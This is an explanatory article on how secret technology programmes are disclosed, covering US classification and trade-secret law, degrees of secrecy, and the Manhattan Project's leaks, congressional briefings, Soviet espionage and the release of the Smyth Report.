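# How large secret technology programmes are disclosed to the public

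## What makes a programme secret and what counts as disclosure

A secret technology programme is an organised effort to build something new while keeping facts about the effort from outsiders. Governments have run such programmes to build weapons, spy satellites and code-breaking machines. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which produced the American atomic bomb in the Second World War. Companies do the same with unlaunched products and, more recently, with AI systems they have trained but not released. All the programmes that anyone can study became known because somebody talked, the people in charge made an announcement, or an outsider noticed the building site. How the facts come out and who hears them first affect who can copy the technology and who can object to it.

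### State secrets and company secrets

A government classifies information by formally marking it as secret, which limits who may see it and exposes anyone who passes it on to punishment. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American rules. An official with the proper authority may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories (such as military plans or intelligence methods), and the official can identify or describe the damage that its release could do. Information is marked "Confidential" if the expected damage is lower, "Secret" if it is serious, and "Top Secret" if it is exceptionally grave. The official also sets an end date, normally no more than 25 years away. Records of historical value are declassified automatically at 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption, and key design concepts of weapons of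 mass destruction can stay classified for more than 50 years.

Almost the whole system rests on presidential orders of this kind. The most notable exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026), is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The last year with government-wide counts is 2017, when officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones. In a derivative decision, a person summarises, paraphrases or restates secret material in a new document and carries its markings over.

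Trade secrecy is the corresponding protection for companies, and it requires no marking or registration. *Sec. 1839* (2021), a federal statute published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, sets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy are improper means, but taking apart a rival's product to see how it works and developing the same method independently are lawful. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires that the information be "actually secret", so protection ends when the information becomes generally known.

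Compartmentalisation means giving each worker only the information that his or her own task requires. In government it rests on the "need to know". Under Executive Order 13526, people may see classified information only if they have a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need that specific information for an authorised job. A few of the most senior officials may create a special access programme for unusually vulnerable information, with tighter rules than its classification level would normally require and access for only a "reasonably small" number of people. In extreme cases an agency head may limit the Information Security Oversight Office's review of the programme to the office's director. Companies divide up their work in similar ways and have a legal reason to do so, since restricting access is an obvious "reasonable measure" to keep information secret.

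Classified information stays classified after a leak, so an official may still have to refuse to discuss something that newspapers have already printed. A trade secret loses its status once enough people know it, though its owner can still take legal action against whoever gave it away. Officials may not classify a fact to hide a crime, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, whereas companies keep trade secrets so that competitors don't learn them. There is also no time limit on how long a company can keep a formula secret.

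No single American statute makes every unauthorised disclosure of classified information a crime, as the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017) explains. The charge depends on what the person released, to whom, and with what intent. Britain's Official Secrets Act of 1989 is broader than American law. American prosecutors often use the Espionage Act of 1917, which carries up to ten years in prison for passing defence information to someone not entitled to it, and up to life, or in some cases death, for passing it to a foreign government. They have used it against people who said they only wanted to inform the public. A House bill of March 2026, listed in GovInfo's *Classified Information*, would require prosecutors to prove specific intent to injure the United States or aid a foreign power. As of 2017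 the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing a leak.

Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The owner can sue as well, and an employee who tells a reporter about an unreleased product is more likely to be fired and sued than imprisoned, while one who talks about a classified weapon risks prison.

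Companies and states also differ in who controls release. A company may publish its own secrets when it likes, while the executive branch has the power to release state secrets, and presidents can read that power very broadly. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported the president's remark about his acting intelligence director and a former official's warning that careless release could harm cyber tools and foreign relationships. Under Executive Order 13526, the director is supposed to consult the head of the originating agency first.

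In AI, trade secrecy and state secrecy have begun to overlap. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their leading models 30 days before any other organisation gets them, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Agencies must also create a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify, and they would apply it to unreleased models that are trade secrets.

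### How deep a secret is

Legal status does not measure how secret something is. A widely known report with its pages blacked out and a laboratory that nobody has heard of may both be classified Top Secret. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) separated shallow secrets from deep ones, building on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. If an employee's boss holds a closed meeting about her work, what was said is a shallow secret if she knows the meeting took place and a deep secret if she has no idea that it did.

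A deep secret is one whose existence outsiders do not suspect, so they cannot ask about it. Outsiders know that a shallow secret exists, but its keepers withhold the content. The National Security Archive, a group that requests government records under the Freedom of Information Act, has pointed out that information is difficult to request if you do not know it exists. Even a good guess may not help, because an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds records whose existence is classified.

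Scheppele had two private parties in mind, one keeping the secret and one from whom it was kept. Pozen objected that a state contains too many people for that model to fit. Some officials know the secret, others could find out, and others do not suspect there is one, so the same secret can be deep for one group and shallow for another. He treated depth as a matter of degree and judged it on four dimensions.

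One factor is how many people know that the secret exists. Each additional person might talk, and also adds to the memos and conversations from which others can infer it. Another factor is what kinds of people know. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only intelligence officers know about the plot, everyone who knows has similar training, the same mission and a habit of silence. If a few Justice Department lawyers also find out, they may try to stop the plot or take their objections to other officials, because their job is to enforce the law.

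Another dimension is how much people know: whether they know that someone is hiding something, roughly what it is, and how they might learn more. Published classification rules help a little, since they at least tell citizens that the government hides the names of its agents. They help much less with secrets nobody would expect. During the Second World War Americans knew that their government had military secrets, but Pozen argues that they had no effective notice that it might be conducting radiation experiments on human subjects. The last dimension is how soon people know, and in particular whether they learn in time to affect the decision. If the public hears about an assassination plot just after the killing, the plot was still a deep secret.

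Suppose a government is building a machine in a disused salt mine to read a rival's encrypted messages. The same machine can be a deep or a shallow secret, depending on who knows about it and how much they know. The secret is deepest when only the people in the mine and one minister know. The budget lists the work as mine maintenance, and the legislature approves the money without question. The secret is shallower once the minister has briefed a legislative committee and the justice ministry's lawyers. Members of opposing parties can then object or cut the funds, though the public still knows nothing. It is shallowest when the government has announced that it runs a code-breaking centre in the mine and what the centre costs, and withholds only which codes the machine can break and how.

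Pozen gave no formula for weighing the dimensions against each other, so the scale can be used to classify clear cases, but close ones require judgement. For example, a secret kept by ten thousand loyal soldiers may or may not be deeper than one kept by six quarrelling officials. The answer also depends on how the secret is described, which Pozen called the problem of specification. Wartime Americans expected new weapons, but hardly any expected a nuclear one. Part of his case against deep secrets applies only to governments, because they act in their citizens' name and spend their taxes. The four dimensions fit companies well enough, but a firm hiding a new engine owes outsiders much less than a government owes its citizens.

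### Who learns what

Defining disclosure as a change in what a particular audience knows about a programme removes much of this difficulty. Four audiences matter most. Rivals, such as foreign states or competing firms, can copy the technology or prepare against it. The legislature can change the law or refuse funding, and because it contains opposing parties, some members have a reason to expose what others would rather hide. The programme's workers can refuse to work, resign or warn others, but only over what they understand. The public can vote and protest.

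An audience may also learn of a programme's existence, purpose, scale (the money, people and equipment) or method without learning the rest. A welder in the salt mine knows that the project exists and has some idea of its size, but may believe that he is building a seed bank. At the middle stage of the programme, audiences might know the following.

| Audience | Existence | Purpose | Scale | Method |
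|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Suspects | No | Rough guess from satellite photographs | No |
| Legislative committee | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the budget | No |
| Most workers | Yes | No | In part | Own task only |
| Public | No | No | No | No |

A disclosure gives at least one group new information about the programme. If a minister explains to a legislative committee how a secret machine works, the legislature learns the method but the public learns nothing new.

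Information about a secret programme can reach outsiders in several ways. A leak occurs when someone with legitimate access to secret information passes it to outsiders without permission to share it. A plant looks like a leak but has the leadership's approval. In an official announcement, those in charge say that a programme exists and give the details they choose. A demonstration is a use or display of a capability that proves it exists without explaining how it works. Detection from outside means inferring a programme from its signatures, which are traces such as power use, construction, purchases or missing publications. Late declassification is the authorised opening of records long after the events, often because a time limit has run out.

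### Two hard cases

A programme can be disclosed to one group and remain a deep secret to another, as when a foreign power's spies have known about it for years and voters at home have not. This is an uncomfortable position for a government, because the standard defence of state secrecy is that it keeps information from adversaries. Pozen notes that the foreign targets of a secret will often have a weaker claim to the information than an average citizen, yet in this case they have it and the citizens don't.

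The government can reply that it may not know the spies succeeded, and that an announcement could confirm a report the rival only half trusted, or alert other states. These arguments are narrower than the original one, and they weaken as it becomes obvious that the rival knows. If secrecy would mainly protect the minister's reputation, Executive Order 13526 would not allow an American official to keep the programme classified.

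Suppose a newspaper reports the machine in the salt mine and hardly anyone believes it. The public has learned very little, and a historian would be wrong to date the disclosure from that article. But a reader who gives the story a one-in-ten chance of being true can now look for the mine on a map, file a records request or write to a legislator, none of which was possible while the secret was deep. In Scheppele's account, a secret is shallow if outsiders have even "some shadowy sense" that information is missing. The article has therefore led some readers to suspect that the programme exists, but has left its method about as secret as before. A rival with other evidence to check the article against may take it far more seriously.

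The opposite is what Pozen calls an open secret, which everyone knows but no official will confirm. His example is the Soviet labour camps. The Communist Party wanted people to fear them, but officially acknowledging them would have invited scrutiny. Announcing an open secret tells the public almost nothing new about the programme, but it makes it much harder for officials to keep refusing to answer questions about it. A legislature may value that more than new information.

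## Who knew of the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima

In March 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the Army-led Manhattan Project and demanded "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Roosevelt's officials took this to mean hiding even the fact that a secret project existed. In Pozen's terms, they wanted a deep secret. The main sites were a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee (which the Army called the Clinton Engineer Works); a plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington; and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. By 5 August 1945, the day before the bombing of Hiroshima, hundreds of thousands of people knew that at least one of these places existed, but far fewer knew what it was for.

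### The workforce

At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, a labour force comparable to the American car industry's, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a more exact figure of 125,310 for June 1944, taken from a once-secret personnel report. But in an average month about 20% of the construction workers at Hanford and 17% of those at Oak Ridge left. Allowing for this turnover, Wellerstein estimates that some 485,000 people worked on the bomb during the war, or about one American in 250. The larger number matters more for secrecy because workers who left still knew what they had seen.

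A worker on the Manhattan Project usually saw little of it. The project enforced strict compartmentalisation, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project* by the US government's National Counterintelligence Center. Employees worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss what other teams were doing. The Army also split up the plants' blueprints so that nobody could work out the whole from one part, and it told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several firms.

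As a result, most workers knew only about the activity at their own site, and generally did not know exactly what their building produced. Officials gave the staff of Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of its process and product. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and learned only that it was secret, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*. Only project officials and top scientists understood the project's aim. In the personnel report that Wellerstein found, Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, accounted for at most a couple of thousand of the contractors' employees.

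Scientists resented the compartmentalisation rules. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy hampered people's work. The physicist Leo Szilard later told Congress that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because people who each had half of an idea could not talk to each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and devised the policy, thought the policy made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Neither claim can be tested. Szilard also said that important matters "gradually leak through anyway", which suggests that the scientists knew more than the rules allowed.

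Compartmentalisation could not stop physicists outside the project from deducing that it existed. Newspapers and scientific journals had speculated about uranium fission before the project began. In February 1942 Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, admitted that the subject could not be as secret as he would have liked. He suggested that the government might one day have to take in practically every physicist in the country who knew the field and put them under control. In early 1945 seven visiting Indian scientists alarmed project security by asking to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. According to Wellerstein, they explained that they had deduced what the Americans were doing, as any technical person might have done.

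### The press

Wartime press censorship in the United States was voluntary. The Office of Censorship, a federal agency, published lists of subjects that editors and broadcasters agreed to avoid. It could rebuke offenders but not fine them, so it often had to try to stop others from repeating a story after a newspaper had printed it.

On 28 June 1943 the office's director, Byron Price, asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing or atomic fission. His request also covered military uses of heavy water, cyclotrons and radioactive materials, and a list of substances that included uranium and plutonium. Groves and the Army's intelligence chief had feared that such a request, which would give every newsroom in the country a list of materials the government wanted kept out of print, might do more harm than good. They agreed to it because Nathaniel Howard, Price's assistant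 director and a former newspaper editor, insisted that nothing else would keep the project out of the papers.

The censors persuaded the Army that total silence near the plants would attract attention. The government had displaced about 1,200 residents to build Hanford, and some of the land cases had gone to court. Local papers could therefore report such matters as long as they did not reveal the site's purpose or connect it with the project's other sites. Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran Hanford, promised the newspapers that they would get the story when it broke, and by his own account, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, he kept his word on the day of the first bombing. The project's staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for accidental disclosures.

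Several press reports revealed parts of the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state, and the news agencies picked up the story. At almost the same time, Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft service as saying that the Clinton Engineer Works was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The National Counterintelligence Center credits the Office of Censorship with getting both stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

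Wellerstein considers John Raper's article in the *Cleveland Press* of 13 March 1944 the worst press leak of the Manhattan Project, and reprinted it in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (2013). Raper, a columnist, had been on holiday in New Mexico. Under the headline "Forbidden City", he described a guarded town of 5,000 to 6,000 people called Los Alamos, on the site of a former boys' school, and named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director. He had heard that no mechanic was allowed to finish a piece of work before passing it on, which only slightly exaggerated the compartmentalisation rules. He had also been told that people nearby had heard tremendous explosions, and the laboratory had in fact begun testing explosives the previous summer.

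Raper also got a good deal wrong. He placed Los Alamos east of Santa Fe, when it lies to the north-west, and he wrote that only about half a dozen residents could leave without special permission. He had only gossip about the town's purpose. Some people thought Oppenheimer was developing poison gas, and others thought it was ordnance. Raper's favourite story was about a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft and had supposedly stalled local drivers' cars. When he asked his informants whether they had heard this from the drivers themselves, they had always heard it from a friend.

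The article never mentioned atoms. Wellerstein rates it so dangerous because it would have given a German spy the name of the place and of a leading theoretical physicist, though the spy would have had to work out the rest. Groves made sure that no one else reprinted the story, and the Office of Censorship stopped *Time* from following it with a piece on atom smashing on the West Coast, which might have revealed the connection to atomic research. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the columnist was in his sixties.

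The security staff at Los Alamos did not think they could have prevented the article. They thought Raper had combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. The site had employed thousands of construction workers from the area, and the former school's director said everyone in Santa Fe knew there was some scientific project up there. Los Alamos was a shallow secret to them, and they lost interest after several months without learning more.

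One project insider thought a radio talk had been potentially more damaging. In a recollection reprinted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, he described a network broadcast about the possibilities of an atomic explosion, which, unlike Raper's account, had the right subject. A scientist outside the project had some idea of the work, probably from project scientists in his city, and a friend of his wrote the script. The reporter read it from a small local station, where it seems nobody had checked it against the censorship rules.

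### Loose talk

In late 1944 Groves commissioned an internal history of the project, which eventually ran to thirty-six volumes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, the volume on security records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, as well as about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) described these as "confirmed" espionage and "acts of sabotage", which is too strong, at least for sabotage. The National Counterintelligence Center found no wartime incident that investigators had definitely traced to enemy agents. When somebody drove nails through electric cables at Oak Ridge, for example, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

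Most of the 1,500 leaks were careless talk, and few were like the deliberate disclosures that modern officials make to reporters. Investigators still tried to trace each one to its source, because a careless remark might be the only sign of a spy's work. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South gave sermons comparing the enormous energy in a little uranium-235 with the greater power of God. Agents traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and judged it harmless. Employees who had leaked usually got a reprimand, a reminder that the Espionage Act might apply and a warning not to do it again.

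Some investigators worked under cover. One spent more than two years as a hotel clerk, and another became a bellhop and was promoted to bell captain within a few months, as Aftergood (2014) recounts in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. The count of 1,500 covers only the leaks that investigators found, so the true number must be higher. The official history emphasised patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers more than punishment. Security officers had little choice but to appeal to these motives, because they could not tell most employees what they were protecting.

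### Congress

Wellerstein observes that Germany probably could not have stopped the project by learning about it, but Congress could have cut off its money or forced a public debate. The project's leaders at first avoided this risk by drawing on general funds that Congress had already given the Army. By early 1944 they expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, more than they could obtain without help.

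Roosevelt ordered briefings for the leaders of both parties in Congress. On 18 February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, went with Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to see the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the House majority and minority leaders. Stimson explained the cost, Bush the likely power of the bomb and Marshall its place in Allied strategy. The three congressmen promised to handle the appropriations so that nobody would discover what they were for. Four senators received a similar briefing in June and promised silence. These briefings covered seven legislators, but Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* gives the number as eight and adds that Congress approved $800 million that year in an innocuous clause.

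Other members knew they were paying for something secret. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, asked House subcommittees for money in closed sessions and mentioned the project "in a general way". In February 1945 he told one subcommittee that it had already cost $1.2 billion, and declined to answer several further questions. Patterson reported "growing restlessness" among members who kept hearing about the sites from their constituents (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945). He thought this was bound to happen with 120,000 people on the payroll and recruiters struggling to find more.

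Senator Harry Truman led a Senate committee that investigated waste in defence spending, and in June 1943 it began inquiring into land purchases near Pasco, Washington, for what became the Hanford plant. Stimson asked him to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it. According to Patterson, the committee at one point decided to visit Pasco anyway, and the War Department refused. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* says he was unaware of the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, by which time he was Vice President. Both accounts can be true, because Truman knew of an expensive secret plant in Washington state but not that it was part of an atomic bomb project. On 25 April Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing, bringing a 23-page paper by Groves. The meeting took no more than 45 minutes,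 according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, a member of the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. War Department officials had talked him out of a trip to Oak Ridge in late 1943. On 23 February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard about scientists selling the President a scheme for "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the material would supposedly destroy Berlin. He threatened to oppose the budget and air the rumours in public unless he learned more. Patterson met him the next day and scolded him for dictating such a letter to a stenographer. Although Patterson was asking Engel and two colleagues to fund the project, he told them that he did not know its nature.

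Engel had heard most of the secret, but he thought the rumours fantastic and worried mainly about waste. Stimson promised to let him visit part of the project, and so persuaded him not to raise objections on the House floor. In May, Groves took him and four other committee members around Oak Ridge for two days, and they came back satisfied that the Army had spent the money well. No senators made a comparable visit until after Japan surrendered.

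### The Soviet Union and the Axis

The Soviet Union was receiving information from inside the laboratories while members of Congress were being turned away. By February 1943 American agents knew that Communist sympathisers at the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley were passing data to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into jobs where it could watch them. The next year another Berkeley scientist gave Soviet officials information about the reactor process for making plutonium, some of the chemistry, and the British scientists who had recently joined the project.

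A Soviet agent with an engineering background spied on the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. By the time the FBI discovered him in April 1944, he had sent considerable technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York. One of his suspected contacts, by then an Army officer in northern Canada, had classified papers in his luggage.

The most useful material came from Los Alamos, where nobody caught the spies until after the war. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, stole classified data for the spy network of his sister and brother-in-law, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee on the British team there, learned much of the bomb's technical design and passed it on. The Nuclear Museum concludes that the spies contributed to the first Soviet bomb in 1949 but did not slow the American project.

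The project's internal history was much more optimistic. It states that agents had detected attempts at espionage and that prompt action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount" of information. Aftergood dates this passage to 1944. The New York Times dates the security report to December 1945, several months after counterintelligence officers learned about the spying at Los Alamos, so the passage may come from an earlier draft that was never corrected. The newspaper also described the officials as unaware that the Soviet Union was trying to steal the secret, which is hard to reconcile with the dismissals at Berkeley. The officials knew about the Soviet attempts but wrongly believed they had uncovered all of them.

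Project leaders expected Germany and Japan to mount a vigorous spying campaign but never found one. An early 1944 report mentioned "suspicious indications" but no actual Axis espionage. There is also no sign that either country took much interest in Raper's article, if anyone there read it.

### The best-kept secret of the war

On 9 August 1945, the *New York Times* quoted the director of the Office of Censorship, which had helped to keep the bomb secret, calling it the "best-kept single secret of the war". Whether that description is accurate depends on whose knowledge one considers.

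| Audience | Existence | Purpose | Scale | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most workers | Yes | No | Own site | Own task only |
| Editors and broadcasters | Hints | Hints | Local papers, in part | No |
| Seven congressional leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes | In outline |
| Other members of Congress | Many | Rumours | In part | No |
| American public | Rumours near the sites | No | No | No |
| Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | At least in part | Much of it |
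| Germany and Japan | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign |

The Manhattan Project seems to have been best hidden from the two enemy powers, though the only evidence is that nobody has found a sign that they knew. It was also a secret from the general public, who were astonished when Truman announced the bomb. It was less secret in Washington. Wellerstein has called the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon something of an "open secret" there, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. That may go too far, since Engel had heard the truth and dismissed it as fantastic, but enough people in the capital had heard such rumours that the project was no longer a deep secret there.

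Workers on the Manhattan Project knew it existed, but the Army did very well at hiding from most of them that they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Wellerstein attributes the secrecy partly to luck, because many of the pieces of information were available to any enemy who thought of putting them together.

The United States failed to keep the project secret from the Soviet Union, whose officials began receiving information from Berkeley more than two years before Truman had his first full briefing. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin, who already knew about it from his spies, replied that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

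## Official announcements: how the atomic bomb was made public

On 6 August 1945, thirteen days after Truman's remark to Stalin, the White House announced the atomic bomb to the public. Officials had been preparing the announcement since early 1944, and they had planned what to withhold as carefully as what to release. On 12 August the War Department published a book-length history of how American scientists had developed the weapon. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, knew of no other case in which a concise history of a secret weapon came out within days of its first use. General Groves, who had enforced the project's secrecy, was one of the keenest supporters of publication. He expected the book to help him keep the remaining information secret.

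### The preparations

Henry DeWolf Smyth, who wrote the Smyth Report, was a Princeton physicist who also worked at the project's Chicago laboratory. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), he recalled discussing a public history in autumn 1943 with James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who helped direct the project. Conant and Vannevar Bush corresponded about the idea in March 1944, and the project's leaders asked Smyth to write the history that month.

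Bush and Conant were among a few senior people who worried about the "Interim", their name for the time between the first use of the bomb and the passing of laws to govern atomic energy. They thought citizens would need some basic facts to make sensible decisions. On 19 September 1944 they told Stimson that after the first use it would be essential to publish "a rather detailed history", with the main scientific facts and credit for individual scientists. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* includes their letter.

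The Army also wanted a journalist to write about the project, so in April 1945 Groves asked the managing editor of the *New York Times* to lend him William Laurence, the paper's science writer, for the rest of the war. Laurence could visit almost any site and interview the leading scientists, according to a history in The Conversation, and he soon knew more about the project than all but a handful of the people working on it. He wrote articles that the Army could give to other newspapers when the news broke. Editors could use them as sources or copy them, and Wellerstein notes that the Army encouraged copying.

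Laurence helped with deception as well as publicity. People near the first test explosion in New Mexico in July saw an enormous flash, and he wrote the press release telling them that an ammunition dump had blown up. On 9 August he flew with the mission that bombed Nagasaki, and his newspaper articles about the bomb won a Pulitzer Prize. Some journalists have since argued that his attachment to the military compromised him, and that he played down the effects of radiation. Editors who reprinted his work in August 1945 had no independent way to check it.

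Arthur Page, a vice-president of the telephone company AT&T and a pioneer of corporate public relations, wrote the version of the President's statement that the White House eventually used. A surviving draft, *President Truman's Press Conference Speech*, leaves the name of the target city blank. In a memorandum cabled to Truman at the Potsdam conference, Secretary of War Stimson explained that he had revised the text to reflect the recent ultimatum to Japan, the "dramatic results" of the test and minor British suggestions. He needed the statement ready by 1 August because the schedule was moving so fast.

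Smyth, meanwhile, was writing a complete account from which he would later remove the secrets. He did not know whether it would ever be published. On 1 February 1945 he sent Oppenheimer a draft chapter on Los Alamos that already left out nearly all the numerical constants. Oppenheimer did not reply until April, and he was not pleased with the draft. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, found that almost all of Oppenheimer's corrections concerned passages that the security reviewers cut anyway.

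### The statements of 6 August

Truman was still sailing home when his acting press secretary, Eben Ayers, handed out the announcement at 11 a.m. The announcement was 1,160 words long, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (2006). In *Statement by the President Announcing the Use of the A-Bomb at Hiroshima*, Truman (1945) said that the bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT and that the United States was producing more of these bombs and developing stronger ones. He called Hiroshima "an important Japanese Army base" and did not mention its civilian population.

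Truman also compared the bomb's energy with the force that powers the sun. This gave readers an idea of its scale but would have misled anyone who took it literally, because the sun joins light atomic nuclei and the Hiroshima bomb split heavy ones. He said he did not intend, for the time being, to reveal the technical processes of production or all the military applications. He promised to ask Congress for a commission to control atomic power within the United States.

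The War Department issued a companion statement the same day, *Stimson Press Release* (Stimson, 1945), which gave the locations of the two plants in Tennessee, the plant at Hanford and the laboratory near Santa Fe, and named Oppenheimer as the laboratory's director. Raper's newspaper column had published much of the information about the laboratory seventeen months earlier, but now the government had confirmed it. Stimson acknowledged that scientists in many countries had known the fundamental science before the war. He withheld the exact methods of producing the bombs and "the nature of their action".

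Like Truman, he chose details that reflected well on the government. He wrote that members of Congress who asked about the project had been "most cooperative" and had accepted the need for secrecy in good faith, although one of them, Albert Engel, had made threats.

By the end of the day the public knew that the project existed, what it was for and where its main sites were. Newspapers also reported the cost, about $2 billion according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014). Only the method remained almost entirely secret, and a book about it was awaiting the President's approval.

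### What could go into the Smyth Report

Groves, Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, drew up rules for the book in spring 1945. According to Wellerstein, these were the first declassification rules anyone had written for the atomic bomb. A fact could qualify for inclusion because readers needed it to understand the project as a whole, or because it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists. The authors also judged whether it was safe to publish, using these tests:

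- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- They could deduce or guess it from what they knew, once they learned that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
- Fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The second test took account of the bombing. Before Hiroshima, a foreign physicist could not be sure that a chain reaction would make a practical weapon. The bombing removed that doubt, which made any reasoning that assumed such a weapon would work much easier to follow. As late as 31 July, officials tightened the wording from information that "can be deduced" to information that "will surely be deduced". Tolman then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph against the rules.

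Basic nuclear physics passed these tests easily, but most of the practical work did not. Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry left out because he thought an average scientist could not get the supplies needed to repeat them. Smyth told Oppenheimer that he was not entirely clear how to apply this criterion. It makes more sense if Groves was thinking of a foreign government, which could get the supplies and use the instructions.

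The reviewers removed all mention of implosion from Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. In this technique, used in the Nagasaki bomb, ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a nuclear explosion. The chapter on Los Alamos hardly goes beyond April 1943, and Hanford gets two paragraphs although it used a fifth of the project's resources. Smyth did warn readers at the start of the bomb chapter that security prevented him from discussing much of the work.

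Other gaps are harder to see. One chapter covers gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the uranium isotope used in bombs by passing a uranium gas through porous barriers. Smyth explained the principle and some simple calculations, but did not describe how to make the barriers. He only hinted at the problem of the gas corroding the equipment, and left out the solution, which was to coat everything in nickel. Wellerstein points out that an untrained reader could easily have taken the chapter for a detailed account.

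Smyth had intended to call the book *Atomic Bombs*, but that title was too revealing to print in advance, so officials planned to add it with a rubber stamp at the last moment. In the rush they forgot, except on the copy deposited at the Library of Congress. The long subtitle became the official title, but most people called the book the Smyth Report.

### Groves's reasons for publishing

About half a million people had worked on the bomb, and after Hiroshima many of them would want to talk about it. Groves feared that if they didn't know which facts were still secret, they would gradually reveal all the secrets. A published report would show them what they could discuss. In his foreword to the *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945), Groves wrote that it contained all the scientific information the government could safely release, and that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission faced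 "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

The same concern led Groves to ask Smyth to include more names. Scientists and contractors who felt they had not received proper credit might seek it after the war and reveal secrets in the process. Groves also worried that uncontrolled disclosures might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". He had already seen at Hanford that reporters usually settled for a limited story but dug up a good deal themselves if they were given nothing.

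Stimson was much less sure. In his diary entry for 1 August 1945, reproduced by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books (2008), he described the draft as some two hundred pages long and impossible for him to read in the time left. He wrote that he, Groves and the others would all have preferred not to publish if they could have relied on the scientists to avoid "reckless statements". Because they could not, Groves had decided that publication was "the lesser evil". Stimson admitted that Groves's support for publication influenced him greatly because Groves was so conservative.

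In his preface, Smyth gave a different reason, close to Bush and Conant's original one. He wrote that citizens were ultimately responsible for national policy and needed information to exercise that responsibility. Most could not be expected to follow the physics, so he aimed the book at scientists and engineers who could explain it to them. In 1962 Smyth called it odd that people who wanted to release as much as possible and people who wanted to release as little as possible had both supported the book.

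On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Truman decided to release the Smyth Report. According to Bush's later account, the President heard the arguments on both sides, stared at the ceiling, said he regretted having to make such decisions and ordered the release. Journalists received the report on 11 August, and the public received it on 12 August.

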